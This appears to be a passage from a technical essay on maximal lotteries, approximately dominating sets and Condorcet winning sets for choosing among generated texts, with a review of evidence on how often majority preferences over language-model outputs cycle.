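When the alternatives are points in a known space, volume can replace the generator's probabilities. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers several people who want different things from one automated decision-maker. The alternatives are policies, which set the probability of each action in each situation. Each policy corresponds to a point in a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the point's coordinates give how often the policy leads to each combination of situation and action.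 The share of the polytope's volume that a set of policies fills is used in place of the set's probability under D.

They show that a veto core exists here too, and that every person ranks the polytope's centre of mass above at least 1/e (about 37 percent) of all policies by volume. The proof requires each person's reward to be a weighted sum of the recorded frequencies, so it doesn't apply to texts, which have no centre of mass.

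Alamdari and colleagues compared several rules in a simulation where five people each cared about a different warehouse and only one warehouse could be inspected at a time. Maximising the policy's lowest rank across the five people gave nearly equal results, with a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means complete equality. Maximising total reward gave an index of 0.44 and nearly ignored one person. But using volume is also a choice of D, because describing the same policies by their action probabilities, instead of by how often each action occurs, would give different volumes and could give a different winner.

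A guarantee for one generator carries over to another only if the two are similar. If a text loses to at most 5 percent of what the first generator writes, and the second writes every text at most four times as often as the first, then the text loses to at most 20 percent of what the second writes. If the second generator often writes texts that the first never does, the guarantee gives no limit. The same model with a different prompt can be such a second generator, so whoever writes the prompt influences which texts pass.

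## Randomised winners and small winning sets

In the town choosing a starting time for its 24-hour reading, every time loses to half of the others, so no single choice gives a better guarantee than one half. A lottery does better because, against any fixed rival time, an average of half the residents prefer a time drawn uniformly at random. The short list {midnight, noon} also works because every other time loses to one on it. Midnight beats every time before noon, and noon beats every time after it.

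### The game behind the lottery

Two players each name a text without knowing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the majority margin of her text over the second player's, and the second player's payoff is minus that number. Each may draw a text from a lottery. A maximal lottery is one whose average payoff is at least zero, whatever text the opponent names.

Such a lottery always exists on a finite list, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem implies that the game has a value v such that the first player has a lottery that earns at least v on average against every text, and the second has one that holds the first to at most v. The most the first player can guarantee is therefore v, and the most the second can guarantee is −v. Both choose from the same texts and face the same payoffs, so these amounts are equal and v is zero. The first player's lottery therefore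 at least breaks even on average against every text. On an infinite list the argument can fail, as it does when the options are the whole numbers and every voter prefers larger ones.

Suppose 100 residents vote on the library board's three drafts: 45 rank them x, y, z; 30 rank them y, z, x; and 25 rank them z, x, y. The majorities form the same cycle as on the board, but the margins now differ.

| Contest | Votes | Margin | Draft not involved | Its probability in the lottery |
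|---|---|---|---|---|
| x beats y | 70 to 30 | 0.20 | z | 40% |
| y beats z | 75 to 25 | 0.25 | x | 50% |
| z beats x | 55 to 45 | 0.05 | y | 10% |

In a cycle of three, each text's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. To check this against x, count a draw of x itself as one half. The drawn text's average share is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.5, and the sums for y and z are also 0.5. Text y has the biggest win but the smallest probability, because x beats it heavily and loses only narrowly to z.

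For longer lists, a linear program finds the lottery quickly. There is only one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*).

### What the lottery guarantees

If some text beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery always draws it, because any lottery that sometimes drew another text would lose to it on average. If every text loses to some other, the maximal lottery must randomise, because a lottery that always drew the same text would lose to the text that beats it. Without ties, the maximal lottery therefore randomises exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

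Maximal lotteries are composition-consistent, so exact copies of a text don't change the probabilities of the other texts. Suppose z comes in two versions that every resident ranks next to each other, and 60 percent prefer the first. The first version then gets z's whole 40 percent, and x and y keep their 50 and 10 percent. With ten such versions, z would still get 40 percent in total, divided as in the maximal lottery over those ten versions alone.

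Maximal lotteries are also population-consistent, meaning that if two separate electorates would both choose the same lottery, so would the two combined. This is because the combined margins are weighted averages of the separate ones, so a lottery whose expected margin against every text is at least zero in each electorate also meets that condition in the combined electorate.

Brandl and colleagues prove that no other rule for choosing lotteries satisfies both conditions, given some background assumptions. The main ones are that the rule responds continuously to votes, respects a unanimous vote between two alternatives and almost always returns a single lottery. Under the same assumptions, no rule that selects a set of alternatives without weighting them satisfies both conditions. Population-consistency is the central property of Borda's method, and H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed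 in 1978 that no ordinary Condorcet-consistent rule has it. Brandl and colleagues therefore present maximal lotteries as a way to settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. The theorem is a strong reason to prefer maximal lotteries to other lotteries, but a weaker reason to randomise at all, since a group could give up population-consistency instead.

Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy of a response can change the lottery, however close the copy is. For example, if a beats b by a margin of 0.001, the lottery always draws a. Suppose we add a paraphrase a′ that beats a by 0.001 and loses to b by 0.001. The three texts then form a cycle with equal margins, so b's probability jumps from zero to one third. But always choosing a still loses to nothing by more than 0.001, so a guarantee that allows a small tolerance can survive even when the probabilities change sharply.

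### Thirty-nine texts

A group that wants a list instead of a random draw could use a dominating set, which is a list such that every text off it loses to or ties with at least one text on it. The list {midnight, noon} is an example. For 10<sup>100</sup> texts, a list of 333 is always enough, by the logarithmic bound used earlier for entering the uncovered set. But no fixed length is enough for every total number of texts, because Paul Erdős proved in 1963 that some tournaments need a list whose length grows with the logarithm of the total, and by McGarvey's theorem voters can produce those tournaments.

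*Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) proves that, for a small tolerance ε, every election has a list of about π/(8ε²) alternatives such that no alternative beats a uniform draw from the list by an average margin above ε. The list may repeat alternatives, and its length does not depend on the number of voters or the number of alternatives.

| Tolerance ε | Length of the list | Largest average vote for any rival |
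|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 157 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 3,927 | 51% |

Since the bound holds on average over the list, any given rival must get 60 percent or less against at least one text on it. A much shorter list may be enough for a particular electorate. On the clock, five equally spaced starting times are enough for ε = 0.1. The worst rival is a time just before one of the five. It beats that one almost unanimously and averages 50 percent against the other four.

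The proof samples the list from a maximal lottery:

1. For each voter and each text a, take the probability that she prefers a to a draw from the maximal lottery. Averaged over the voters, this is at most one half, because a can't beat the lottery.
2. Draw k texts from the lottery. The voter's new probability is the share of these k texts that she ranks below a.
3. Line up the lottery's texts from her least to her most preferred, giving each a segment as long as its probability. Drawing from the lottery is then the same as picking random points between 0 and 1. For any text a, her new probability is the share of points to the left of a certain position, and her old one is the position itself.
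4. The largest excess of the new probability over the old, for all texts at once, is therefore at most the largest excess of the share of points over the position. Statisticians know this quantity from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its expected value is about √(π/(8k)), however many texts there are.
5. The average excess over all voters has the same bound, so at least one sample of k texts meets it. Against a uniform draw from that sample, no text gets more than 1/2 + √(π/(8k)) of the vote on average.

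The formula is approximate, and the exact values that Charikar and colleagues compute for short lists are better. For four texts, the exact tolerance is 0.277, while the formula gives 0.313.

Ingo Althöfer proved a similar result for general two-player games in 1994, but with an extra factor of log m for m options, because his proof has to control the sampling error separately for every option. With 10<sup>100</sup> texts and ε = 0.1, his result requires about 11,500 draws. Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi later showed that the factor is unavoidable, using a game in which a coin flip decides which option wins each pairing. In such a game, some option beats everything on any given short list outright.

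Voters can produce the same pattern of wins, but not with such large margins. In McGarvey's construction, all but two voters split evenly on each pair, so the margins are tiny. The third step of the proof uses the structure of rankings. If sampling hardly changes a voter's probabilities for two texts close together in her ranking, it can't change them much for any text in between, so a few evenly spaced checks per voter limit the error for every text.

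Romain Bourneuf, Pierre Charbit and Stéphan Thomassé independently proved that lists of order 1/ε² exist. Their method applies to more kinds of structure but gives much larger lists. At ε = 0.01, their bound is 5,227,032 texts. Charikar and colleagues show that some elections need lists of at least order 1/ε, and conjecture that 1/ε² is the correct order.

### Lists made from generated texts

The theorem guarantees that a good list exists but doesn't give a way to find one, because its proof uses draws from the maximal lottery and not from a generator. If all voters prefer larger numbers and the numbers stop at 10<sup>100</sup>, the maximal lottery always draws the largest number, but 39 uniform draws will almost certainly miss it.

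A weaker guarantee is possible relative to the generator's distribution D. Suppose we draw n texts from D, set the last one aside, and compute the maximal lottery over the rest. If the number of voters is odd and no text repeats, the last text beats this lottery exactly when the maximal lottery over all n texts gives it positive probability. Since each text is equally likely to be last, the chance that a fresh draw beats the lottery over the first n − 1 texts is the average number of texts given positive probability by the lottery over all n, divided by n.

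Brandt and Seedig, cited by Brandl and colleagues, simulated several models of voters with up to 30 alternatives and found that maximal lotteries mixed fewer than four alternatives on average. If generated texts behaved similarly, a newly drawn text would beat a lottery computed from 29 texts less than 14 percent of the time. The chance is higher in electorates like the clock, where the lottery mixes many texts.

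A union bound like the one for sample winners covers every electorate. Among 4,500 draws from D, the theorem guarantees that some 39 (possibly with repeats) form a list that none of the 4,500 beats by more than 0.1 on average. If more than 5 percent of D beats a particular list of 39 draws by more than 0.1, the probability that the other 4,461 draws all miss this 5 percent is below 10<sup>−99</sup>. There are about 10<sup>96</sup> ways to choose the 39, so the chance that more than 5 percent of D beats the theorem's list by more than 0.1 is below one in a thousand.

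This argument, which is not in Charikar and colleagues' paper, works even when majorities cycle. In that case, the earlier guarantee for a single text was only that the Copeland leader beats 45 percent of D. However, finding the list this way requires the vote shares for about ten million pairs.

### Five texts that no majority rejects

Lists can be much shorter if different voters may prefer different texts on the list to the rival. The library board's list of x and y was an example, since no majority preferred z to both. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced such lists, called Condorcet winning sets, in 2011. Zhihao Jiang, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang implicitly showed in 2020 that 32 texts are always enough. Charikar and four co-authors reduced this to six, and Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) reduced it to five in *A Few Good Choices*. Some elections need three,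 so the smallest number that is always enough is three, four or five.

The proof for five texts constructs a lottery from an artificial market, in which voters spend random amounts of tokens on texts at personal prices. A voter's "top third" is the set of texts she likes best that together make up 33.1 percent of the lottery's probability. Each text in this set costs her nearly a whole token, and total spending is limited, so no text can be in the top third of more than about 33.1 percent of voters.

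If we draw five texts from this lottery, all five miss a given voter's top third with probability 0.669<sup>5</sup>, or 13.4 percent. So at least one list of five misses the top third for at most 13.4 percent of voters. A voter can prefer a rival to every text on the list only if the list misses her top third or the rival is in her top third. At most 46.5 percent of voters meet either condition, less than a majority. With four texts, the best upper bound from this calculation is 52.8 percent.

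Five texts make a short list, but the guarantee implies little about any single text on it. Suppose there are five camps of equal size, each with its own favourite text, and everyone ranks text d second. The five favourites form a Condorcet winning set, and every voter prefers one of them to d. Yet d beats each of them by 80 to 20, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the group had to adopt one of the five, 80 percent of its members would prefer d. The list would be perfect if each member could instead use her own favourite.

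An approximately dominating list rules this out. With ε = 0.1, no rival can average more than 60 percent of the vote against such a list, so the five favourites don't qualify, because d averages 80 percent against them.

Song and colleagues object that such lists are impractically long when the tolerance is small. They also think it odd to justify leaving a text out of a long list by comparing it with just one listed text. In their alternative, each voter compares the rival with her t-th favourite text on the list. When t = 2, a list of 19 texts is always enough to ensure that, for any rival, at least half of the voters prefer two or more listed texts to it. The five favourites fail this condition because each voter prefers only one of them to d.

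### Learning the lottery from votes

So far the vote shares have been exact. With noisy votes, two copies of a learning algorithm can approximate the maximal lottery by playing the game against each other. In each round, each copy picks a text, and a random voter chooses between the two. The copy whose text wins scores 1 and the other scores −1. Over many rounds, each copy learns to score almost as well on average as the best fixed text would have in its place. No text then beats their average play by much, so that average is an approximately maximal lottery.

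*Contextual Dueling Bandits* analyses this method, called sparring, in a setting with prompts. A policy is a rule that picks a response for each prompt, and the goal is a lottery over policies that no single policy beats. With K responses per prompt and N policies, sparring has regret of order √(KT log(N/δ)) after T rounds, except with probability at most δ. This bound depends on N only through its logarithm, even though the method assumes nothing about which policies beat which.

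For a plain list of K texts, each policy always picks the same text, so N equals K. A fixed tolerance then requires on the order of K log K votes. Finding the bipartisan set exactly takes on the order of K² comparisons even without noise, so accepting a tolerance requires far fewer comparisons when the list is long.

With many policies, the obstacle is computation. For 16 responses, 10<sup>100</sup> policies, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for sparring gives about 93,000 votes before constant factors, but the algorithm has to store a weight for every policy. Two other algorithms in the paper avoid this by calling a routine that finds the best policy for any given set of costs. Their formula gives about 1.5 million votes because it contains K² instead of K, the number of responses. All three bounds grow with K, so if a policy may give any of 10<sup>100</sup> answers to a prompt,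 they are useless unless one first samples a short list of responses for each prompt.

Some electorates should be easier than these worst cases. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) restates a result from a successor to *Contextual Dueling Bandits* by Akshay Balsubramani and colleagues. If the maximal lottery is unique and mixes s texts, the regret is of order √(sT), plus terms that depend on the particular preferences. For the three drafts, s is 3, and adding a thousand losing drafts would not change the main term.

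It is still unclear how many votes a particular electorate requires. Maiti (2025), in *Open Problem*, asks for the fewest noisy samples needed to find an approximate equilibrium of a given two-player game. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, studied games in which one player has only two options. According to *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits* (2025), near-optimal bounds exist for such games and for games where neither player needs to randomise, but the known bounds for larger games were not optimal.

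Neither of these cases covers majority cycles. When both players choose from the same two texts, the game is an ordinary majority vote, and when neither needs to randomise, there is a Condorcet winner or a tie for that position. So even the library's three drafts fall under the open problem.

Two papers from 2026 come close to it. *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) bounds the number of samples needed for games of any size, including those with several equilibria. The bound grows in proportion to 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/ε². However, it also grows with the number of pairs and with constants that depend on the game, and an upper bound alone doesn't show what rate is optimal.

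Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, solves a related problem. The learner controls one player, sees the opponent's choices and tries to limit regret, the total shortfall from the value of the game. Zhang's algorithm keeps regret to order log² T in every finite game, even against an opponent who adapts. The constant depends on the game in an unspecified way, so the result can't be used to calculate how many residents a library should poll. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) likewise finds that learning is easier without a cycle. Its regret bound is of order √T for games with a unique equilibrium, and improves to log T when that equilibrium doesn't randomise.

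### Changing the payoff

The game doesn't have to use the margin itself as its payoff. Some definitions of the lottery count only wins and losses, and one could also exaggerate large margins by cubing them. For the 100 residents, these choices give quite different lotteries:

| Payoff | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Margin | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Cubed margin | 66% | 0.5% | 34% |

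Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which payoffs preserve which guarantees when no pair ties. Ψ(t) is the payoff for a text that gets a share t of the vote. The Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only solution in every election exactly when Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half and strictly below Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. The payoff therefore need not increase with the size of the majority.

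Smith consistency requires the lottery to draw only from the top cycle, also known as the Smith set. If Ψ is continuous, this holds exactly when Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every losing share t < 1/2 and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t. The second condition means that a win raises the payoff above Ψ(1/2) by as much as the corresponding defeat lowers it. Cubed margins meet both conditions.

These results matter when a trained model predicts the vote shares, as it does when developers train language models towards such a lottery, because the model's errors can be treated as a distortion of the payoff. Shi and colleagues conclude that the Condorcet winner still wins as long as the model predicts the right majority for each pair and an even split between a text and itself. Errors in the size of a majority therefore don't displace the Condorcet winner, but in a close contest even a small error can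 reverse the result.

Brandl and colleagues show that the lottery rule based on cubed margins is composition-consistent but not population-consistent, so it could choose the same lottery for each of a town's two neighbourhoods but not for the town as a whole.

### Objections to choosing by lot

Many people would reject a public decision made by chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. They think lotteries are more suitable for small, recurring decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who proposed maximal lotteries independently in 1992, thought the problem was public acceptance, not fairness, and noted that ancient Athens filled public offices by lot.

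A related objection is that an average means little to a group that draws only once. A cautious voter may prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery even if she likes the lottery's typical draw better. If the decision can be divided, the group can use the probabilities as shares instead of drawing. The library could follow x for half the year, z for 40 percent and y for 10 percent.

The draw also leaves a majority dissatisfied. If it selects x, 55 of the 100 residents would rather have z. Their complaint is fair, but any choice from a cycle leaves some majority preferring another option, and a fixed rule for breaking the cycle would dissatisfy the same majority every time. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it.

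Randomising also need not sacrifice worst-case quality. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and others for voters who score each text between 0 and 1 and whose answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with steepness η. In the worst case, the highest average score of any text is about η/2 times the maximal lottery's expected average score. No rule can guarantee a smaller factor, to leading order, if each voter answers only one comparison. For the Borda winner, this factor is at least about η and at most of order η².

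A more serious objection is that the lottery does nothing for a permanent minority. In the town with camps of 51 and 49 percent, it always draws the larger camp's favourite. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth change of payoff can make the lottery reproduce a chosen target distribution in general, so rescaling the margins won't make it proportional.

Random dictatorship, which picks a random voter and adopts her first choice, would give the smaller camp its favourite 49 percent of the time. It is the only method that never selects a text everyone likes less than another and never lets a voter gain by misreporting her ranking. Maximal lotteries rule out such manipulation only when there is a strict Condorcet winner. But random dictatorship uses only first choices, so with the five camps it would never select d, which 80 percent of voters prefer to any text it could select.

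## Whether majorities over texts really run in circles

Lotteries and short lists are worth using only if no text beats all the others. The practical importance of the results on cycles therefore depends on how often majorities over texts cycle, and on whether the cycles involve the best texts or only mediocre ones.

### Small panels and long lists

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), gives the strongest theoretical case for cycles. They use the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. Each labeller (their word for a voter) ranks the responses by drawing one for first place with probability proportional to its weight, then drawing second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, a labeller ranks them in that order with probability 4/7 × 2/3,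 or about 38 percent. Labellers draw independently, and equal weights make all rankings equally likely.

The theorems require bounded weights, meaning that every weight lies between two fixed positive numbers A and B, however long the list gets. With at least three labellers and n responses, the probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e<sup>−c₂n</sup>, where c₁ and c₂ depend on A, B and the number of labellers.

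A simple case shows why cycles become so likely. With three labellers, three responses form a cycle only if the labellers hold the three rotations of one order, as on the library board. If all rankings are equally likely, this happens in 12 of 216 combinations, or one in 18. If 300 responses are split into 100 separate groups of three, the results in different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.3 percent.

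The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. For m labellers it is of order n<sup>1−m/⌈m/2⌉</sup>, up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This gives n<sup>−1/2</sup> for three labellers and n<sup>−2/3</sup> for five, and it approaches 1/n for large odd panels. Lisa Sauermann proved this rate in 2022 for odd panels with equal weights, and Liu and colleagues extended it to all bounded weights.

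The exponent for three labellers has an intuitive explanation. To win, a response must have no rival above it in two of the three rankings. If it is in the top 1/√n of all three, about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1 rival is above it in any given two, so it has a fair chance of winning. A given response ranks that high in all three with probability n<sup>−3/2</sup>, so the probability that one of the n responses wins is about n × n<sup>−3/2</sup> = n<sup>−1/2</sup>.

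For equal weights, a more careful calculation, not in their paper, gives about 2.8/√n − 2/n. The table compares this with a lower bound on the chance of a cycle somewhere on the list.

| Responses | Chance of a Condorcet winner, three labellers | Chance of some cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57% | at least 43% |
| 100 | 26% | at least 85% |
| 1,000 | 9% | over 99.9% |

The theorem establishes a rate at which the chance of a winner declines, but it doesn't show how likely a winner is on any list that somebody would actually generate. For three labellers with equal weights, its explicit upper bound on that chance falls below 100 percent only beyond about 10<sup>30</sup> responses. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the threshold is about 10<sup>93</sup> responses.

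### What the Luce model leaves out

In the model, a random labeller ranks response i above response j with probability λ<sub>i</sub>/(λ<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub>), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the population that the labellers come from has no majority cycles. Every cycle in the theorem therefore arises because the panel is small.

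Such a cycle is real if the labellers are the whole group, as on a three-member board, because it then describes what the group wants. If they are a sample from a city, the cycle is noise, and polling more people will remove it as long as the weights differ. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models, which give each response a single score, will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences. This holds for the panel of labellers, but under their assumptions a reward model would represent the wider population's preferences perfectly.

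Bounded weights are also a strong assumption for generated text. If B is ten times A, any labeller has at least a one in 11 chance of ranking the worst response above the best. Gibberish ranks above a sensible answer less often than that. If instead each response has a tenth of the weight of the one before it, then with three labellers the first response has a more than 97 percent chance of beating all the others, however long the list is.

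Generated lists probably fall in between, with a group of strong answers and many weaker ones. The relevant n is then roughly the number of serious contenders. If only 100 of 10,000 responses are serious contenders and the rest rarely win, the chance that a winner exists is closer to the 26 percent for 100 responses than to the 3 percent for 10,000.

Liu and colleagues show that the chance of a winner still goes to zero if a minority of the labellers have arbitrary, even coordinated, rankings. But shared standards can make a winner very likely until the number of texts is enormous. Suppose 49 of 101 labellers put the same text first and the other 52 rank everything at random. A rival beats that text only if at least 51 of those 52 prefer the rival, which has a probability of about 10<sup>−14</sup>. Even with a million rivals, the chance that any of them beats it is about one in 80 million.

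The Luce model also treats responses as unrelated, so in the model a labeller who likes one draft about Sunday opening is no more likely to like its paraphrase. Real disagreement often has a structure that limits cycles. Single-peaked preferences, for example, rule them out however many responses there are.

Finally, a cycle somewhere on the list need not involve the best responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses:

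| Share preferring the row to the column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| y₂ | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| y₃ | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| y₄ | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, but y₄ beats all three. Because of the cycle, no scoring of the four responses can agree with every majority, but a group that needs only one response can choose y₄, the Condorcet winner.

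### How small samples create cycles

Noise alone can make majorities appear to cycle, so it helps to know how many false cycles to expect before looking at data. Suppose a population is evenly split on each of the three pairs among three responses. If different people judge each pair, as in many preference datasets, the three recorded majorities are independent coin flips. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the chance of a false cycle is 25 percent, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce it. Sixteen equally popular paraphrases contain 560 groups of three, so about 140 of those groups would appear to cycle.

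False cycles are much rarer if the same people rank all three responses, because each person's ranking links the results for the three pairs. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a false cycle is 5.6 percent for three people and rises to only 8.8 percent for a very large panel.

More answers do make false cycles rarer when the population has a real preference. Suppose 55 percent prefer x to y, 55 percent prefer y to z, and 60 percent prefer x to z, so there is no cycle. The table shows how often separate polls on the three pairs would still produce a cycle.

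| Answers per pair | Chance of a false cycle |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22% |
| 11 | 20% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 4% |
| 401 | 0.05% |

With only a few answers per pair, these polls therefore produce almost as many cycles as coin flips would. A study that counts cycles in sparse data needs to compare its count with the number that the same sampling would produce from an electorate whose majorities have no cycles.

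Real cycles can also be hard to detect. In the strongest three-text cycle that voters with rankings can produce, each majority is two thirds, and about 37 answers per pair are enough to get all three results right 95 percent of the time. In the example from Liu and colleagues, two of the majorities in the cycle are 51 percent, and each of those pairs would need nearly 10,000 answers.

### Human votes

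In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed maximal lotteries from human votes between language models. Their main dataset comes from LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. They used 37,109 votes on 23 models, divided by prompt language into English, Polish, Russian and Chinese.

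On the pooled votes, the lottery gives all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model beats it in the recorded majorities and there is no cycle at the top. There may be cycles among lower-ranked models, but Khalaf and colleagues don't report how many.

Contests between models, however, combine judgments of different responses to different prompts, and averaging over prompts can hide cycles or create them. Suppose three prompts are equally common and all voters agree on how to rank three models' answers to each. If the three rankings are rotations of one another (ABC, BCA and CAB), the models form a cycle even though the answers to each prompt do not. Answers to every prompt could also cycle while one model wins on average.

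The results by language are less certain than the pooled ones. For each pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues calculated how often two randomly chosen language groups would prefer different models. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, this happened 42 to 47 percent of the time. Disagreement was greatest for Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, where the English votes favored Opus 4 and the votes in the other three languages favored Gemini.

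That result rests on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, ten Russian and five Chinese. If Chinese-language users actually preferred Opus 4 by 60 to 40, a sample of five votes would still show the opposite majority 32 percent of the time. The five largest disagreements come from 253 pairs of models, so chance has probably exaggerated some of them. The Chinese data average only about ten votes per pair, few enough to produce many false cycles.

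Khalaf and colleagues also propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the worst result over a range of possible mixtures of the groups. When they protected against every possible mixture, the lottery for LMArena spread its probability over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

An ordinary maximal lottery mixes because majorities conflict with one another, but a robust lottery can also mix because groups of voters disagree, so this mixture isn't evidence of a cycle. Suppose there are only two models, and one language group prefers the first by 60 to 40 while another prefers the second by the same margin. The robust lottery gives each model 50 percent, even though two alternatives can't form a cycle.

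The paper gives an invented example of a cycle among Spanish-language users. Each of its three majorities is 80 to 20, which exceeds the two-thirds limit that applies when every voter ranks the options.

Sampling noise also affects the winner. Khalaf and colleagues computed the lotteries from 80 percent of the votes and tested them on the rest. The pooled lottery's win rate was about six percentage points lower on the new votes than on the votes used to compute it, while the most robust lottery's was about two points lower. A winner chosen from sparse votes therefore tends to look better than it is, even when there is no cycle.

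A direct test would be to have the same people rank the same texts and then count the majority cycles. Existing data, such as the rankings of AI-generated answers that Dong and colleagues used, would be suitable. The results should show separately how often there is any cycle and how often there is no Condorcet winner, because only the second affects the choice of a single text.

The small top cycles that Seedig found in real elections are only indirect evidence about majorities over texts. Elections usually have a short list of candidates who differ in recognizable ways. A generator can produce hundreds of texts of similar quality, which makes close majorities more likely, and therefore cycles too.

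### One model's inconsistent choices

A language model's judgments can also contradict each other when it repeatedly compares the same items. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task several times, with four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation.

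They tested whether the inconsistencies could be random noise around a single ranking. They measured the size of violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the earlier condition under which margins never shrink as items get further apart in the ranking. They compared these with violations in simulated data, where the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two items' overall win rates. The observed violations were significantly larger in nearly all cases and remained significant when the wording and order were held fixed.

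Such a violation can occur without a cycle. The earlier electorate with two Sunday drafts violates the condition by 30 percentage points, even though its majorities follow the order a, b, c. The significance tests therefore don't show how often the models' choices cycle. The paper describes one cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

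Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistencies with a mixture of rankings. In their model, each comparison follows a Bradley–Terry model with one of up to five sets of scores, chosen at random, except that some choices are coin flips. The mixture generally predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

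The factual tasks show why a model's inconsistency is poor evidence about human majorities. Cities have a definite order by population, yet it took more than one ranking to describe the answers of four of the seven models. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The transitivity condition failed in 13.8 percent of the groups of three cities that included Denver, compared with 5.7 percent of all such groups. The inconsistency looks like confusion about particular cities rather than a conflict between values.

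The study also fitted the mixture to human choices in the moral dilemmas, using an existing crowdsourced dataset. It found three rankings, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The ranking with the most weight mostly favors protecting children and pregnant women. The second favors protecting law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives.

Majorities can stay consistent even when people disagree deeply and follow several different rankings. If each comparison followed one of these three rankings without error, the one with 59 percent would decide every majority, and there would be no cycle. Errors within each ranking complicate this. Cycles arise more easily when no single ranking accounts for more than half of the choices, as on the library board.

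The inconsistencies matter when a language model replaces human voters, because a procedure that asks one model to compare texts may find a cycle even if the people it is meant to represent would produce none. Asking the model each question more times makes its vote shares more precise, but doesn't bring them closer to the public's.

### Metrics and tasks as voters

In a third kind of study, the "voters" are measurements. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each metric, such as accuracy or response time, ranks the language models, and one model beats another if it does better on more metrics. The results for formal logic include this cycle:

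| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Output length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by less than a tenth of a second and a sixth of a byte, differences that hardly any user would notice.

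A search over combinations of three metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, or 89 percent. The benchmark has complete results for 22 models, which form 1,540 groups of three. A subject counts if even one of those groups forms a cycle, so the 89 percent is not the rate at which cycles occur.

A fairer estimate comes from the main experiment, which tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics on every subject. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority preference was transitive in 93.65 percent of the 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings of the same size. At most 6.35 percent of cases contained a cycle, because some failures of transitivity may have come from ties, which are possible when the number of metrics is even.

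How often majorities were transitive depended heavily on which metrics were used as voters. With three measures of accuracy, which nearly always agree, majorities were transitive in practically every case. With two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency, the figure was 99.94 percent. With one measure of accuracy plus time and length, it fell to 80.84 percent, so almost one case in five had a cycle. By analogy, a group whose members care about different things should produce more cycles than a group with a common standard, although three metrics are a poor model of a population.

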